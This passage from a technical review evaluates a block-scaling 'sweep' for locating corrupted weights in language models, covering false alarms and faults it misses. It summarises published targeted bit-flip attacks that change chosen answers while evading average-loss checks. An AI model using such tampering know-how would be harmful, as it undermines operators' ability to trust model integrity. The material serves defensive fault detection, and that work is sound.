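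Even 69% is too high to guarantee, because the calculation assumes that the eight faults are independent and drawn at random from those an operator might face. Karamat and colleagues chose the faults for their severity, and the two models are closely similar. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), which used the same models for other purposes, lists the same activation function, vocabulary and attention head size for both. The larger model has longer vectors (4,096 components against 3,072) and four more blocks. If something about Llama's design makes damaged blocks easy to find, it would help in all eight tests.

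Karamat and colleagues conclude from the second model that the method carries over to deeper and larger networks. That model has only four more blocks than the first, which is weak support for the claim about depth. The 70B and 405B models in the same family have 80 and 126 blocks, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Karamat and colleagues calculate the number of passes in their sweep for 32 blocks. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, but Llama 3.2 3B, their main test model, has 28, so it needs only 224 passes with eight values of α, or 56 with two. The difference does not affect which block ranked first, but the correct number matters for judging how deep in the stack the faults were.

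### Which faults the tests left out

Seven of the eight faults were in the first half of the stack. In the smaller model, the deepest was in block 12 of 28, so no test covered the last 15 blocks. In the larger model, only the fault in block 28 was in the second half. Since Karamat and colleagues found that later faults change the loss less, the tests mostly covered the part of the stack where damage is easiest to see. The success at block 28 is encouraging but is only one case.

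None of the faults was in the first or last block. Leaving out the first block matters particularly because healthy models often depend on it heavily. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured how much the loss rises when a healthy model skips one layer, which is the same as setting α to 0 for one block. In the transformers they tested, skipping an early layer, often the first, raised the loss most. In Qwen3-8B, the rise from skipping the first layer stood out sharply from the others.

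The eight tests provide some reassurance, because the damaged block outscored the healthy first block every time. But if the first block has the highest score, the operator has to decide whether the cause is damage or the block's ordinary importance, and no test covered that situation.

The faults were also all severe. Karamat and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each damaged model, not one for each fault, but both figures are far below chance. An operator might well want to investigate a loss of five percentage points, which is about the largest average loss from Huang and colleagues' random weight flips. There is no published evidence that the sweep can locate a fault of that size.

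Real hardware faults may not be single flips either. Wang and colleagues physically disturbed the memory of a small computer running an 8-bit language model. Only 12 of 2,500 attempts changed any stored weights, but each of those changed between 8 and 112 weights at once. A burst like this would probably stay within one block if the affected weights are neighbours in memory, so the sweep might find it as easily as a single flip, or even more easily because more weights are wrong.

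The two-fault tests have similar gaps. They reused blocks that the sweep had already found one at a time, and the damaged blocks were at least four positions apart. Nobody has reported results for faults in adjacent blocks, or for a mild fault alongside a severe one. The second case is probably harder, since the search has to detect the mild fault after switching off another block, which changes how the rest of the model behaves.

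### The clean model and the threshold

The clean model passed at τ = 3, so it would also have passed at τ = 6, the threshold Karamat and colleagues used for the damaged models, and the inconsistency does not weaken the clean test. The pass also means that the healthy first block of Llama 3.2 3B did not stand out enough to cause a false alarm, despite the general tendency Abbes and colleagues found.

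Testing one healthy model provides very little evidence about others, and Karamat and colleagues report this test for only one. They do not state how many times they ran it, but this hardly matters because repeated sweeps of the same healthy model will nearly always agree. If a fraction $q$ of healthy models set off a false alarm, the chance of seeing no false alarm in a sample of one is $1 - q$. This is 5% when $q$ is 95%, so a single clean result rules out only false-alarm rates above 95%.

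The test also does not measure false alarms in damaged models, where a healthy block can gain a slope by competing with another block's error. The clean model has no such error, so its scores are a poor guide to how high a healthy block might score when another block is damaged.

Karamat and colleagues compared several values of τ and present their choice as the one that minimises false positives. This suggests that lower thresholds flagged some healthy blocks. They made the comparison on their own test results, so the chosen threshold should perform better there than on new models. In the first version of the paper, they used no threshold and named the block with the highest score. They added the threshold in a later version, after publishing the rankings for these fault sites. A fairer test would fix τ first and then apply it to faults not used to choose it.

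### The missing comparison

Karamat and colleagues do not compare the sweep with any other way of finding damage without a clean copy, though at least two simpler methods are worth testing against it.

One is to scan the stored weights for abnormal values. This requires reading the file once and needs no test questions. In a bfloat16 model, the scan would find a weight of 10³⁶. An 8-bit model is harder to scan. If the largest weight in each matrix sets the scale, as in the scheme described earlier, every matrix contains at least one healthy weight at the end of the range. Llama 3.2 3B has seven large matrices in each of its 28 blocks, so a scan for size alone would flag at least 195 healthy matrices along with the damaged one. The sweep could well do better than such a scan, but nobody has shown that it does.

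The other is to switch off one block at a time and pick the one whose removal lowers the loss most. This takes 28 passes for the smaller model, plus a baseline, instead of 224. It would probably have worked, judging by Karamat and colleagues' repair results. Switching off the damaged block raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, whereas switching off any other block would have left the fault in place. For faults this severe, testing eight values of α may therefore only add computing time.

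Smaller changes in α should be more useful for milder faults. If a fault does less harm than removing the whole block would, switching the block off raises the loss and makes the block look healthy. Weakening the block slightly could still lower the loss and reveal the fault. These milder faults are the strongest reason for the sweep, but the published experiments did not include them.

### A better experiment

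A good starting point would be to damage each of the 60 blocks in the two Llama models, one at a time. Locating all 60 correctly would raise the lower bound from 69% to 95%. A sweep of the larger model with two values of α and 256 questions takes 6.6 minutes under the earlier speed assumptions, so 60 sweeps would take less than seven hours on one GPU.

The severity of the faults should vary too. The researchers could choose a matrix and a weight at random within each block, flip a bit, and measure how much the loss rises. They could group the faults by that rise, perhaps below 0.1, from 0.1 to 1, and above 1, and report the success rate for each group. Most random flips barely change the loss, so filling the upper groups would take many attempts, or faults that change several weights.

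Tests on a wider range of models could follow the design of Wang and colleagues, who studied how to cause damage rather than how to find it. They tested nine models from several developers, picked four regions each from the early, middle and late layers, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They counted an attack as successful if it at least doubled perplexity or halved the task score. A test of the sweep would need an equally definite rule. For example, if the software will switch off every block the sweep flags, flagging two healthy blocks along with the corrupted one should not count as a success.

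Tests on models that are not transformers would also be useful. Mamba, for example, is a type of language model that processes text with a running internal state instead of attention. Abbes and colleagues found that healthy Mamba models depended most on layers near both ends of the stack, not mainly on the early ones. A threshold that works for Llama could therefore fail for Mamba, even though Mamba's layers also add their outputs to a running total.

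Testing healthy models matters as much as testing damaged ones. To show with 95% confidence that the method raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of healthy models, the researchers would need to test 59 of them and get no alarms. There are more than enough public models for this, although versions of the same model should not count as independent. The person interpreting the scores should receive healthy and damaged models in random order, without knowing which are which, and should be allowed to answer that nothing is wrong.

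The competing methods (the weight scan, switching off each block, the signed difference $D$, and the slopes from a single backward pass) should all be tested on the same faults. If switching blocks off finds severe faults as well as the sweep does, operators should try it first because it takes less compute. They would then need the sweep only for milder damage, and the most useful result of the experiment would be the smallest rise in loss at which the sweep still finds the right block. Without that number, an operator whose sweep finds nothing can't tell whether the weights are intact or the fault is too small to detect.

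## Healthy blocks that look corrupted

The sweep flags a block that behaves unlike the rest, so it depends on healthy blocks behaving alike. Karamat and colleagues assume this, describing the scores of intact blocks as "small and consistent". One healthy Llama model passed their test, but studies of other healthy models have found that some blocks matter far more than others. A healthy block can therefore get a high score because the model depends on it heavily.

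### How much healthy blocks differ

The most extreme figures come from Basu and colleagues, who compressed GPT-2 Small one layer (what this method calls a block) at a time and measured perplexity on about 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 23 before compression. Compressing any one of layers 6 to 10 raised it to between 26 and 29, but compressing layer 0, the first layer, raised it to 1,539,140. In a separate test, compressing a single matrix in layer 0 raised it to 459,927.

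Perplexity exaggerates the contrast between layers because it is the exponential of the loss, which is what the sweep uses. Compressing layer 0 raised the loss by 11.1, while compressing a middle layer raised it by 0.12 to 0.23, which is still a roughly 50- to 90-fold difference.

The compression was also crude, combining an approximation of each matrix with pruning that ignored the values the weights usually multiply. Basu and colleagues say this inflated the damage. When they used a more careful pruning method, the gap between the most and least sensitive kinds of matrix in GPT-2 Small shrank from about 600-fold to 7-fold. That comparison is between kinds of matrix, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between layers would remain. Other models may have no such gap. In Mistral-7B, careful pruning of half the weights in any one layer raised perplexity by at most 0.07.

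Removing a whole layer is closer to what the sweep does, since it is the same as setting α to 0. Basu and colleagues did this with LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 when healthy. Removing layer 12 raised perplexity by only 0.22. For 21 of the 31 layers they could test, removal raised it by less than 0.5, which is less than 0.09 in loss. They single out the first two layers, 0 and 1, as catastrophic to remove.

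Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed single layers from three other healthy models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The last column gives the results as losses.

| Model | Layer removed | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | 5 | 5.1% | 0.05 |
| | 15 | 5.4% | 0.05 |
| | 13 | 6.5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 11 or 25 | 9.2% | 0.09 |
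| | 3 | 20.2% | 0.18 |
| | 2 | 24.1% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 17 | 2.5% | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 6.6% | 0.06 |
| | 7 | 9.6% | 0.09 |
| | 32 | 11.2% | 0.11 |
| | 1 | 23.0% | 0.21 |
| | 6 | 73.9% | 0.55 |

The three GPT-2 Medium layers look interchangeable, which fits the assumption well, but all three are from the interior of the stack. Garcia was comparing ways to choose layers for pruning, and some method had picked most of the layers in the table as safe to remove, so the full range in each model is probably wider. Even among the layers in the table, the largest increase in loss from removing a Qwen3-8B layer was about 22 times the smallest.

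### Where the important blocks are

Researchers have disagreed about which layers matter most. *TAPIOCA* (Sharma, Naim and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2020 that found the early layers critical, and work from 2019 onwards that emphasised the later ones. Most of the evidence suggests that losing a whole early layer does more harm than losing a later one, as in Abbes and colleagues' tests on transformers.

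Garcia found the same thing in GPT-2 Medium by copying one layer's weights into another and measuring how far the model's predictions shifted. On his scale, the shift was 2.60 for the first two layers and below 0.10 for each of the other 22 pairs of neighbouring layers. Garcia describes the last layer as being as specialised as the first, but that conflicts with the shift of less than 0.10 for the last two layers.

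Basu and colleagues' measurements suggest why the first block might stand out in a sweep too. In GPT-2 Small, the vector leaving layer 0 is about 11 times as long as the vector entering it, so nearly all of what later layers receive is layer 0's contribution. If we scale that contribution by 0.6, the vector shrinks by almost 40%, but the later sublayers normalise their inputs and so still add contributions of about the same size as before. Relative to the vector, those contributions are now about 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as strong. Weakening the first block is therefore roughly the same as strengthening every other block at once, so we should expect the loss to change noticeably.

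The early layers are not always the most sensitive to removal, though. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that models including LLaMA3-8B collapse abruptly when pruning reaches the early-to-middle layers. Falcon-H1 combines attention with the kind of running state that Mamba uses. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing the running-state components from the first third of Falcon-H1's layers cut its MMLU score from 57% to 26%, while removing them from the last third cut it only to 54%. But removing attention from the middle third cut its score on a set of math problems from 40% to zero.

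The last layer can also be the sensitive one. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested six layers of OLMoE, a model in which each layer sends each token to a few of its many experts. Removing the most heavily used expert raised the average loss by 0.08 in the last layer and by 0.03 or less in the other five.

### What uneven blocks do to the z-score

The effect of altering a healthy block can vary so much, even within one small model, that the threshold could misclassify some blocks. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) replaced the weights of each of SmolLM2-135M's 30 layers in turn with the average of its two neighbours' weights. Replacing layer 11 multiplied the perplexity by 635, while replacing layer 12 raised it by 6% and replacing layer 17 lowered it slightly.

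The first and last layers have only one neighbour, which leaves 28 usable figures. If we convert them to losses and treat them as though they were sweep scores, the median is 0.21 and five healthy layers exceed a threshold of 6:

| Layer | 11 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 6.45 | 4.60 | 3.35 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| Robust z-score | 30 | 21 | 15 | 15 | 6.6 |

This example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. Wietrzykowski used only ten test sentences, and replacing a layer's weights is far more drastic than scaling its contribution, so real sweep scores should be more even. But four of the five layers are in the middle of the stack, where an operator warned only about the first block would not expect a false alarm.

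### Single weights with outsized influence

A healthy block can also depend on one or two weights. Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing some single parameters, which they called super weights, could wreck a language model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models by setting the published weights to zero. Zeroing two weights raised OLMo-1B's perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight out of seven billion made perplexity infinite and cut accuracy on a set of science questions from 80% to 26%, about the level of guessing.

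These weights are mostly in the last matrix of an MLP, where they produce unusually large values in the vector that the block adds. The same positions do this whatever the input. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages of text through OLMo-1B, a 16-layer model, the same nine positions in layers 1 to 12 produced the largest values every time.

In a healthy block with a super weight, as in a corrupted block, a single weight can therefore have a very large effect on the block's contribution. But the rest of the model came to depend on the super weight during training. Scaling the block by 0.6 weakens the super weight's effect without removing it, and nobody appears to have measured how much this changes the loss.

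Subramanian and colleagues also set the two largest weights to zero in each of five models for which they had no published positions. This had no effect. Perplexity stayed at 9.51 for Llama 3.2 3B and at 8.92 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These models may still have super weights, because size is a poor way to find them. But Karamat and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B for their clean test, and their other model is a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If Llama 3.2 3B has no super weights, its clean result is less reassuring for a model that does, such as Mistral-7B.

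### From deletion to scaling

Nearly all of this evidence comes from deleting, replacing or compressing parts of a network, whereas the sweep keeps α between 0.6 and 1.4. How well the evidence predicts sweep scores depends on the shape of the loss curve between those settings.

In the simplest case, the loss of a healthy block is a parabola with its lowest point at α = 1. Using the earlier notation, removing the block then costs $\tfrac12 c$ and its BSS is $0.3c$, so

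$$\text{BSS} = 0.6 \times (\text{rise in loss when the block is removed}).$$

This formula would give the Llama 3.1 8B layers in Garcia's table scores between 0.05 and 0.13, and the Qwen3-8B layers scores between 0.015 and 0.33. A fault that raises the loss by several units should easily stand out against these scores, but a mild one might not. In a healthy Qwen3-8B, layer 6 could look very suspicious.

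A block's real loss curve may not be a parabola all the way to α = 0. A block could tolerate any α from 0.6 to 1.4 and then fail suddenly below 0.3, in which case deletion studies would greatly overstate its sweep score. They could understate the score if the loss rose quickly near α = 1 and then levelled off.

There is little direct evidence about scaling. The scaling experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closest, but they converted the models first and scaled each layer's weights instead of its contribution. They also looked only for the lowest point of each loss curve, which was at a scale close to 1 for most layers. The BSS depends on how steeply the curve rises on either side, which they plot but do not analyse. Some healthy layers may also have their lowest loss at a scale further from 1.

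Wietrzykowski scaled the weights of nine seemingly redundant layers at once. A factor of 0.9 raised perplexity by 19% according to the results table and by 49% according to the abstract. A factor of 0.7 raised it from 23 to 928. But multiplying all three MLP matrices by 0.7 cuts the MLP's output to about a third, and the experiment did this in nine layers together, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when one block is scaled at α = 0.7.

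Karamat and colleagues' clean run appears to be the only published sweep that scales every block's contribution in a healthy model from 0.6 to 1.4. Another such sweep would be easy to run, because it needs no damaged models, and it would reveal more about how common false alarms are than any further deletion study.

### Healthy blocks that do harm

The healthy blocks discussed so far are important, and weakening them makes the model worse. A more troublesome false alarm comes from a healthy block that, like a corrupted one, makes the model *better* when weakened.

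Sharma and colleagues found layers that behave this way when the test data differ from the data a model was trained on. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, then repeatedly removed the layer whose deletion improved the score most, stopping when no deletion helped. On a test similar to the fine-tuning data, where the model scored 87.5%, removing any single layer lowered the score. On MMLU, removing layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%. A 120-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in the same way improved from 47% to 54%.

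Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small transformer trained to fit straight lines with slopes and intercepts between −1 and 1. When they tested it on lines with values between −2 and 2, removing layers reduced the average squared error from 0.041 to 0.034. On lines like those in training, the same removals increased the error from 0.000008 to 0.012. The weights were the same in both tests, so whether the layers helped depended on the data. The researchers propose that these layers amplify distortions that unfamiliar inputs introduce, and they support this with experiments that scale residual contributions directly.

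Karamat and colleagues ran their sweeps on MMLU, including one of Llama 3.1 8B. An operator who ran the same sweep on a version fine-tuned for mathematics might find a healthy block where lowering α below 1 reduces the loss. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy on these tasks rather than loss, so the effect on a sweep might be smaller than their figures suggest, but it would still wrongly suggest that the block is corrupted.

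### Telling a false alarm from damage

Three signs together suggest a healthy but important block. It is near one end of the stack and scores high on every kind of test data, its loss curve is roughly symmetrical, and the model gets worse when the block is weakened. The first sign means little alone, because a badly corrupted block will also score high on every dataset, and it may happen to be the first block. The direction of the curve is much more informative:

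| Loss at α = 0.6 | Loss at α = 1.4 | Other test data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Same pattern | Healthy block that the model depends on |
| Falls | Rises | Same pattern | Corrupted block |
| Falls | Rises | Pattern disappears on familiar text | Healthy block that handles the first dataset badly |
| Rises | Falls | Either | Healthy block competing with an error elsewhere |

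"Familiar" means similar to the model's training data, or to its fine-tuning data if it has been fine-tuned. The third row is the reason to run a second sweep on familiar text before trusting a falling loss. A damaged weight should still do harm on that text, while the layers that Sharma and colleagues identified became useful again.

The losses for individual questions may also help distinguish healthy blocks from corrupted ones. *From Observation to Intervention* found that a minority of tokens caused the last layer's high average rise in loss. With seven experts removed, the median rise was below 0.02 in every layer tested, but the worst-affected 5% of tokens in the last layer had rises of at least 2.6. A fault severe enough to ruin a model should affect most questions. If a handful of questions produce nearly all of a block's score, the block is more likely to be healthy with a specialised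 job, although a mild fault that matters only for certain inputs could look the same.

### Remedies

Karamat and colleagues tested none of the following remedies, so the case for each rests on reasoning and on measurements from healthy models.

The signed difference $D$ is the most promising measure. It is zero for a symmetrical curve, however steep, so it should not flag the important blocks that inflate the BSS. Only a positive $D$ suggests damage, and $D$ may even be negative for an essential block, if the loss rises faster when the block is weakened than when it is strengthened. However, $D$ is also positive for a healthy block that handles the test data badly. Combining $D$ with a second dataset covers both kinds of healthy block but requires one more sweep.

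Comparing each block with its neighbours can correct for a gradual trend with depth, but importance often changes abruptly between adjacent blocks. Removing layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raised the loss by 0.55, while removing layer 7 raised it by 0.09. In SmolLM2, removing layer 11 raised the loss by 6.45, while removing layer 12 raised it by 0.06. A neighbour comparison would make layer 6 or layer 11 stand out even more than the ordinary z-score does.

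An operator could also sweep a healthy sibling model and look for the block whose score differs most between the two. This deals with abrupt changes if the sibling has the same ones, which a shared general design does not guarantee. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B have vectors of the same length, yet in Basu and colleagues' tests, pruning half the weights throughout made Mistral's perplexity 11 times worse and Qwen's about 43,000 times worse. The layers whose removal did the least harm were scattered through the middle of LLaMA-2-7B but concentrated near the end of Mistral-7B. The best sibling is the public model from which the operator's version was fine-tuned. Even then, fine-tuning can change which layers help on a given test, and damage in one block shifts the scores of the others. A profile recorded from the operator's own model while it was healthy would be better still. For two values of α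 and 32 blocks, the profile consists of 65 numbers, including the baseline.

The simplest option is to treat the end blocks separately. An operator could leave out the first two and last two layers, as Hinostroza and colleagues did, or require a higher score there. In a 32-block model, leaving out four blocks means one eighth of the model goes unchecked. It also would not be enough for a model like SmolLM2, where layers 8 to 11 still exceed a threshold of 6 with those end layers removed.

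Taking logarithms of the scores removes every false alarm from the SmolLM2 example, though layer 17 has to be left out because its loss fell, and a negative score has no logarithm. Layer 11's z-score drops from 30 to 2.6, below the lower threshold of 3. But the logarithms are so widely spread that a corrupted block would have to score about 2,600 times the median to reach a z-score of 6, which would require its loss to rise by more than 500. When healthy blocks differ this much, overall sensitivity is not a reliable sign of damage under any threshold or transformation, and the operator has to rely on the direction of the curve.

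## Corruption that the sweep misses

A sweep can also make the opposite mistake and find no outlier in a model whose weights are damaged. Karamat and colleagues tested only severe faults, so their results reveal little about how often this happens. The likely misses have six causes:

| Cause | Result of the sweep | Where the damage shows |
|---|---|---|
| A change that alters only chosen answers | Normal loss, no outlier | In those answers, or in a hash saved earlier |
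| A small fault | Nearly normal loss, score within the healthy range | In a much longer test |
| A fault in the embeddings, final normalisation or output layer | High loss, no outlier or the wrong block | In particular tokens, or in a scan of those weights |
| Enormous or undefined values | Loss undefined, or identical in every run | At the first layer with an abnormal output |
| A second fault behind a larger one | One block found, loss still somewhat high | After a repair of the first fault |
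| A damaged expert, or an unusual architecture | Weak or misleading scores | Depends on the design |

### Changes that leave the average loss alone

The BSS adds up changes in an average loss. If a fault affects only the answer to one question, and nothing in the test set resembles that question, the block's error is close to zero on every test input, so scaling that error up or down by 40% barely changes the loss.

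Random faults are unlikely to be so selective, but deliberate ones can be. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, flipped a small number of bits to change three language models' answers to two factual questions, while trying to preserve their other abilities. Afterwards, the int8 versions had these scores for reading comprehension (DROP), mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (TriviaQA):

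| Altered model | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56 | 65 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 81 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62 | 65 | 52 |

An operator could easily take any of these for a working model. The results table has no scores for the unaltered models, so it does not directly show how much the targeted changes hurt performance. It does include versions of the same three models that an older method had altered, and these scored 61% to 73% on TriviaQA, 15 to 30 points higher than the versions with targeted changes. The comparison is rough because some of the older method's versions used a different number format. Still, an undamaged model should do about as well as they did, which suggests that the targeted changes noticeably harmed factual recall. A broad test of general knowledge might therefore raise suspicion where a reading test would not.

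All the altered bits in these results were in the output layer, which the sweep never scales. When Guo and colleagues protected that layer in Qwen3-8B and altered the blocks instead, the int8 version still scored 73 on DROP and 77 on GSM8K. The bfloat16 version's scores fell more, from 71 to 48 on DROP. In Llama, a search that could alter any layer reduced the GSM8K score to zero. A sweep might well find damage like Llama's, but probably not the damage in the int8 version of Qwen3-8B.

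A fault can also affect most of a model's answers while lowering its accuracy only slightly. In their study of single flips, Wang and colleagues examined which answers Llama-2-7B gave to 1,140 exam questions, as well as its accuracy. Of the 64 flips that one search method selected, at least 14 made the model give the same answer to more than half the questions while lowering its accuracy from 47.1% to no less than 42.4%. That answer was usually A. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 of 64 flips cut accuracy by half or more without making any single answer dominate. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy loss alone is not enough to describe a flip's effect.

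Counting how often the model chooses each letter takes no extra runs and would expose the first kind of damage. The loss may expose it too, since a model that leans towards A becomes less confident whenever the answer is B, C or D. Neither check would detect a change to one chosen answer, so the weights may be corrupted even when the loss is normal and the sweep shows no outliers.

### Small faults

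An operator usually starts looking for damage because a test score is lower than expected. For a small fault, the drop may be smaller than the random error in the score. If a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, its score on $n$ random questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a healthy accuracy of 60%, this gives:

| Questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
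|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | ±3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 |

A fault that lowers the score by one to three points is within the margin of error of a test with 200 or 500 questions. A model that has lost two points would still match or beat its healthy score in about 18% of tests with 500 questions. The test needs about 1,100 questions for a three-point loss to equal two standard errors, and 9,600 for a one-point loss. These figures assume that the operator knows the healthy score exactly.

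Li and colleagues saw this problem in practice. Their AI agent had 200 to 500 labelled images. It declared 12 damaged models healthy, and because none of them had usable reference statistics, it had to rely largely on the score. Two of the 12 were object detectors that had lost 5 and 9 points of average precision, the usual accuracy measure for such models. The agent estimated the random error in its measurements, found that the scores were within that error, and stopped after five runs of one model and three of the other.

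The sweep avoids much of this error because it compares runs on the same questions. It can still miss small faults because healthy blocks have nonzero scores too. Suppose a fault raises the loss by $r$, and its harm is proportional to the strength of the block's contribution. Scaling the block by α then changes the loss by $r(\alpha - 1)$, and the eight changes give a BSS of $2r$. The healthy Llama 3.1 8B blocks discussed earlier had estimated scores between 0.05 and 0.13. If the median were 0.08 and the MAD 0.02, a block would need a score of 0.26 to pass τ = 6, so the fault would have to raise the loss by 0.13. That is equivalent to multiplying the probability of every right answer by 0.88. A fault that lowers accuracy by a point or two may well raise the loss by less. More test questions would not help, because the variation between healthy blocks is real.

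Karamat and colleagues criticise LM-Fix, which compares the model's response with a stored one, for missing flips that have little effect. The sweep is weaker still in this respect, because LM-Fix reports any change in the numbers it saved, while the sweep detects only changes large enough to stand out from the differences between healthy blocks.

### Faults outside the blocks

The sweep covers only the blocks. Before the first block, an embedding matrix supplies the starting vector $h_0$ for each token. After the last block, the model applies a final normalisation and an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 components, so these two matrices have about 525 million weights each. Together they hold 13% of the model's weights, so roughly one random flip in eight will hit them.

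Each row of the embedding matrix belongs to one token, so a damaged weight there does harm only when that token appears in the text. If the token is rare, the test set may not contain it. A damaged row of the output matrix, however, can affect every prediction, because the model compares all the token scores each time. If the error makes one score far too high, the model produces the same token repeatedly.

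Damage in the output matrix can also make an undamaged block appear corrupted. Suppose the bad weight multiplies component 706 of the final vector, and block 20 contributes most of that component. Weakening block 20 reduces the error, so the loss falls when α is below 1 and rises when it is above 1, just as it would if block 20 were corrupted.

There is no good place to put α for these parts. Scaling the vector just before the final normalisation has no effect, since normalisation cancels the scaling. Scaling the output scores changes the model's overall confidence, which does not separate damage in the output matrix from damage anywhere else. Scaling $h_0$ is possible, but in the sublayer version of the sweep all the slopes sum to zero, so the slope for $h_0$ adds no information beyond the others.

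Scanning the weights is more practical. Li and colleagues overwrote eight rows of a matrix with noise in several vision models, and a script that zeroed rows of unusual size recovered 94% to 100% of the lost score. A single int8 flip is harder to detect this way. In a row of 4,096 weights with a typical size of 0.02, changing one weight to −0.492 increases the row's norm by only 7%, which ordinary differences between rows could easily hide.

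### Values too large to scale

In bfloat16, the most destructive flips can make the sweep fail completely. Suppose the last matrix of the MLP in block 9 contains a weight of 6.8 × 10³⁶, and the value it multiplies is about 1. The block then adds a component of about that size to the vector. The next normalisation squares every component, which produces a value of nearly 10⁷⁴. This is far too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so the software records it as infinity. It then divides the vector by the square root of infinity, which makes every component zero.

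The final normalisation does the same, so the output matrix receives only zeros and the model gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss is ln 128,000, or 11.8. Setting α for block 9 to 0.6 or 1.4 doesn't change the loss because the square still overflows, and neither does scaling any other block. Every score in the sweep is therefore zero, and so is the MAD, which leaves the robust z-score undefined. The loss changes only when block 9 is switched off.

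If the block's output is itself infinite or undefined, setting α = 0 does not remove it, because zero times either is undefined. The software has to skip the addition instead. The baseline loss is usually undefined as well, so differences from it can't be computed. Some models stop before they produce a loss. When Guo and colleagues allowed flips that push values out of range, all three of their models stopped with a runtime error.

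An operator can easily find these faults without a sweep by running one input through the model and checking each layer's output in order. The damaged layer is the first that receives ordinary numbers and produces infinite, undefined or enormous ones.

The check should include a limit on size, because searching only for infinite and undefined values misses a lot of corruption. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, studied hardware faults in 7,664 training runs and examined what detectors miss when they look only for such values. One of their examples is an exponent flip that changes 3.141 to 3,248, a serious error that these detectors miss because the result is still a finite number.

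### A second fault behind the first

The iterative search should stop a severe fault from hiding a milder one, but neither of Karamat and colleagues' two-fault tests included a clearly milder fault. Li and colleagues' vision study gives some reason for doubt. They damaged some models in two places, shuffling one layer's input channels and reversing another's convolution kernels (small grids of weights). Their agent missed the reversed kernels in all nine runs on a Vision Transformer, including three where it had reference statistics, and in all three runs on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image. In each segmentation run, the agent found the shuffled layer, recovered between 52% and 77% of the lost score through its repairs, and attributed the remaining loss to the data.

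The iterative search does not fail in quite the same way as the sweep, because it scores every block again after each removal. But neutralising a block makes the remaining loss harder to interpret than an exact repair would. Switching off the corrupted block left Llama 3.2 3B ten points short of its healthy accuracy. The missing block may explain the whole gap, or a second fault may account for three of those points. If the second fault is too mild to pass the threshold, the search stops and the operator cannot tell which explanation is right.

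The Vision Transformer runs also combine two of the problems in this section. The reversed kernel was in the patch embedding, the layer that turns pieces of the image into vectors before the first block, so an iterative sweep would not have scaled it in any round.

### Networks without skip connections

In a network without skip connections, each layer's output replaces its input, so $h_{\text{next}} = F(h)$ and there is no separate contribution for α to multiply. The operator can scale the whole output instead, but this reveals almost nothing about which layer is corrupted. Many older image networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive α. If the layers also have no constant terms, multiplying any layer's output by 1.2 multiplies the final scores by 1.2. The loss then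 changes by the same amount whichever layer the operator scales, so every layer gets the same BSS.

Constant terms would make the scores differ slightly, but those differences would have little to do with damage. If each layer normalises its input, scaling the previous layer has no effect. Deleting layers instead is not a workable alternative, because deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance.

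### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models, like OLMoE, have a set of experts in place of each block's MLP. A router scores the experts for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. The output is a weighted sum,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{chosen}} p_e(x)\,E_e(x),$$

where $E_e$ is an expert and $p_e$ its weight. A corrupted expert directly affects only the tokens that the router sends to it, but α for the block scales all the experts and the attention sublayer too.

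*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers of experts for two such models. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128. Suppose that corruption in one expert raises the loss by 2.0 on the tokens it processes, and that the router uses all experts equally. With the same approximation as before, the block's BSS is twice the average rise:

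| | Share of tokens affected | Average rise in loss | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP | 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 0.125 | 0.25 |

With the healthy scores assumed earlier, a block needed a score of 0.26 to pass the threshold. The fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B would score just below that, although the same damage would be obvious in an ordinary model.

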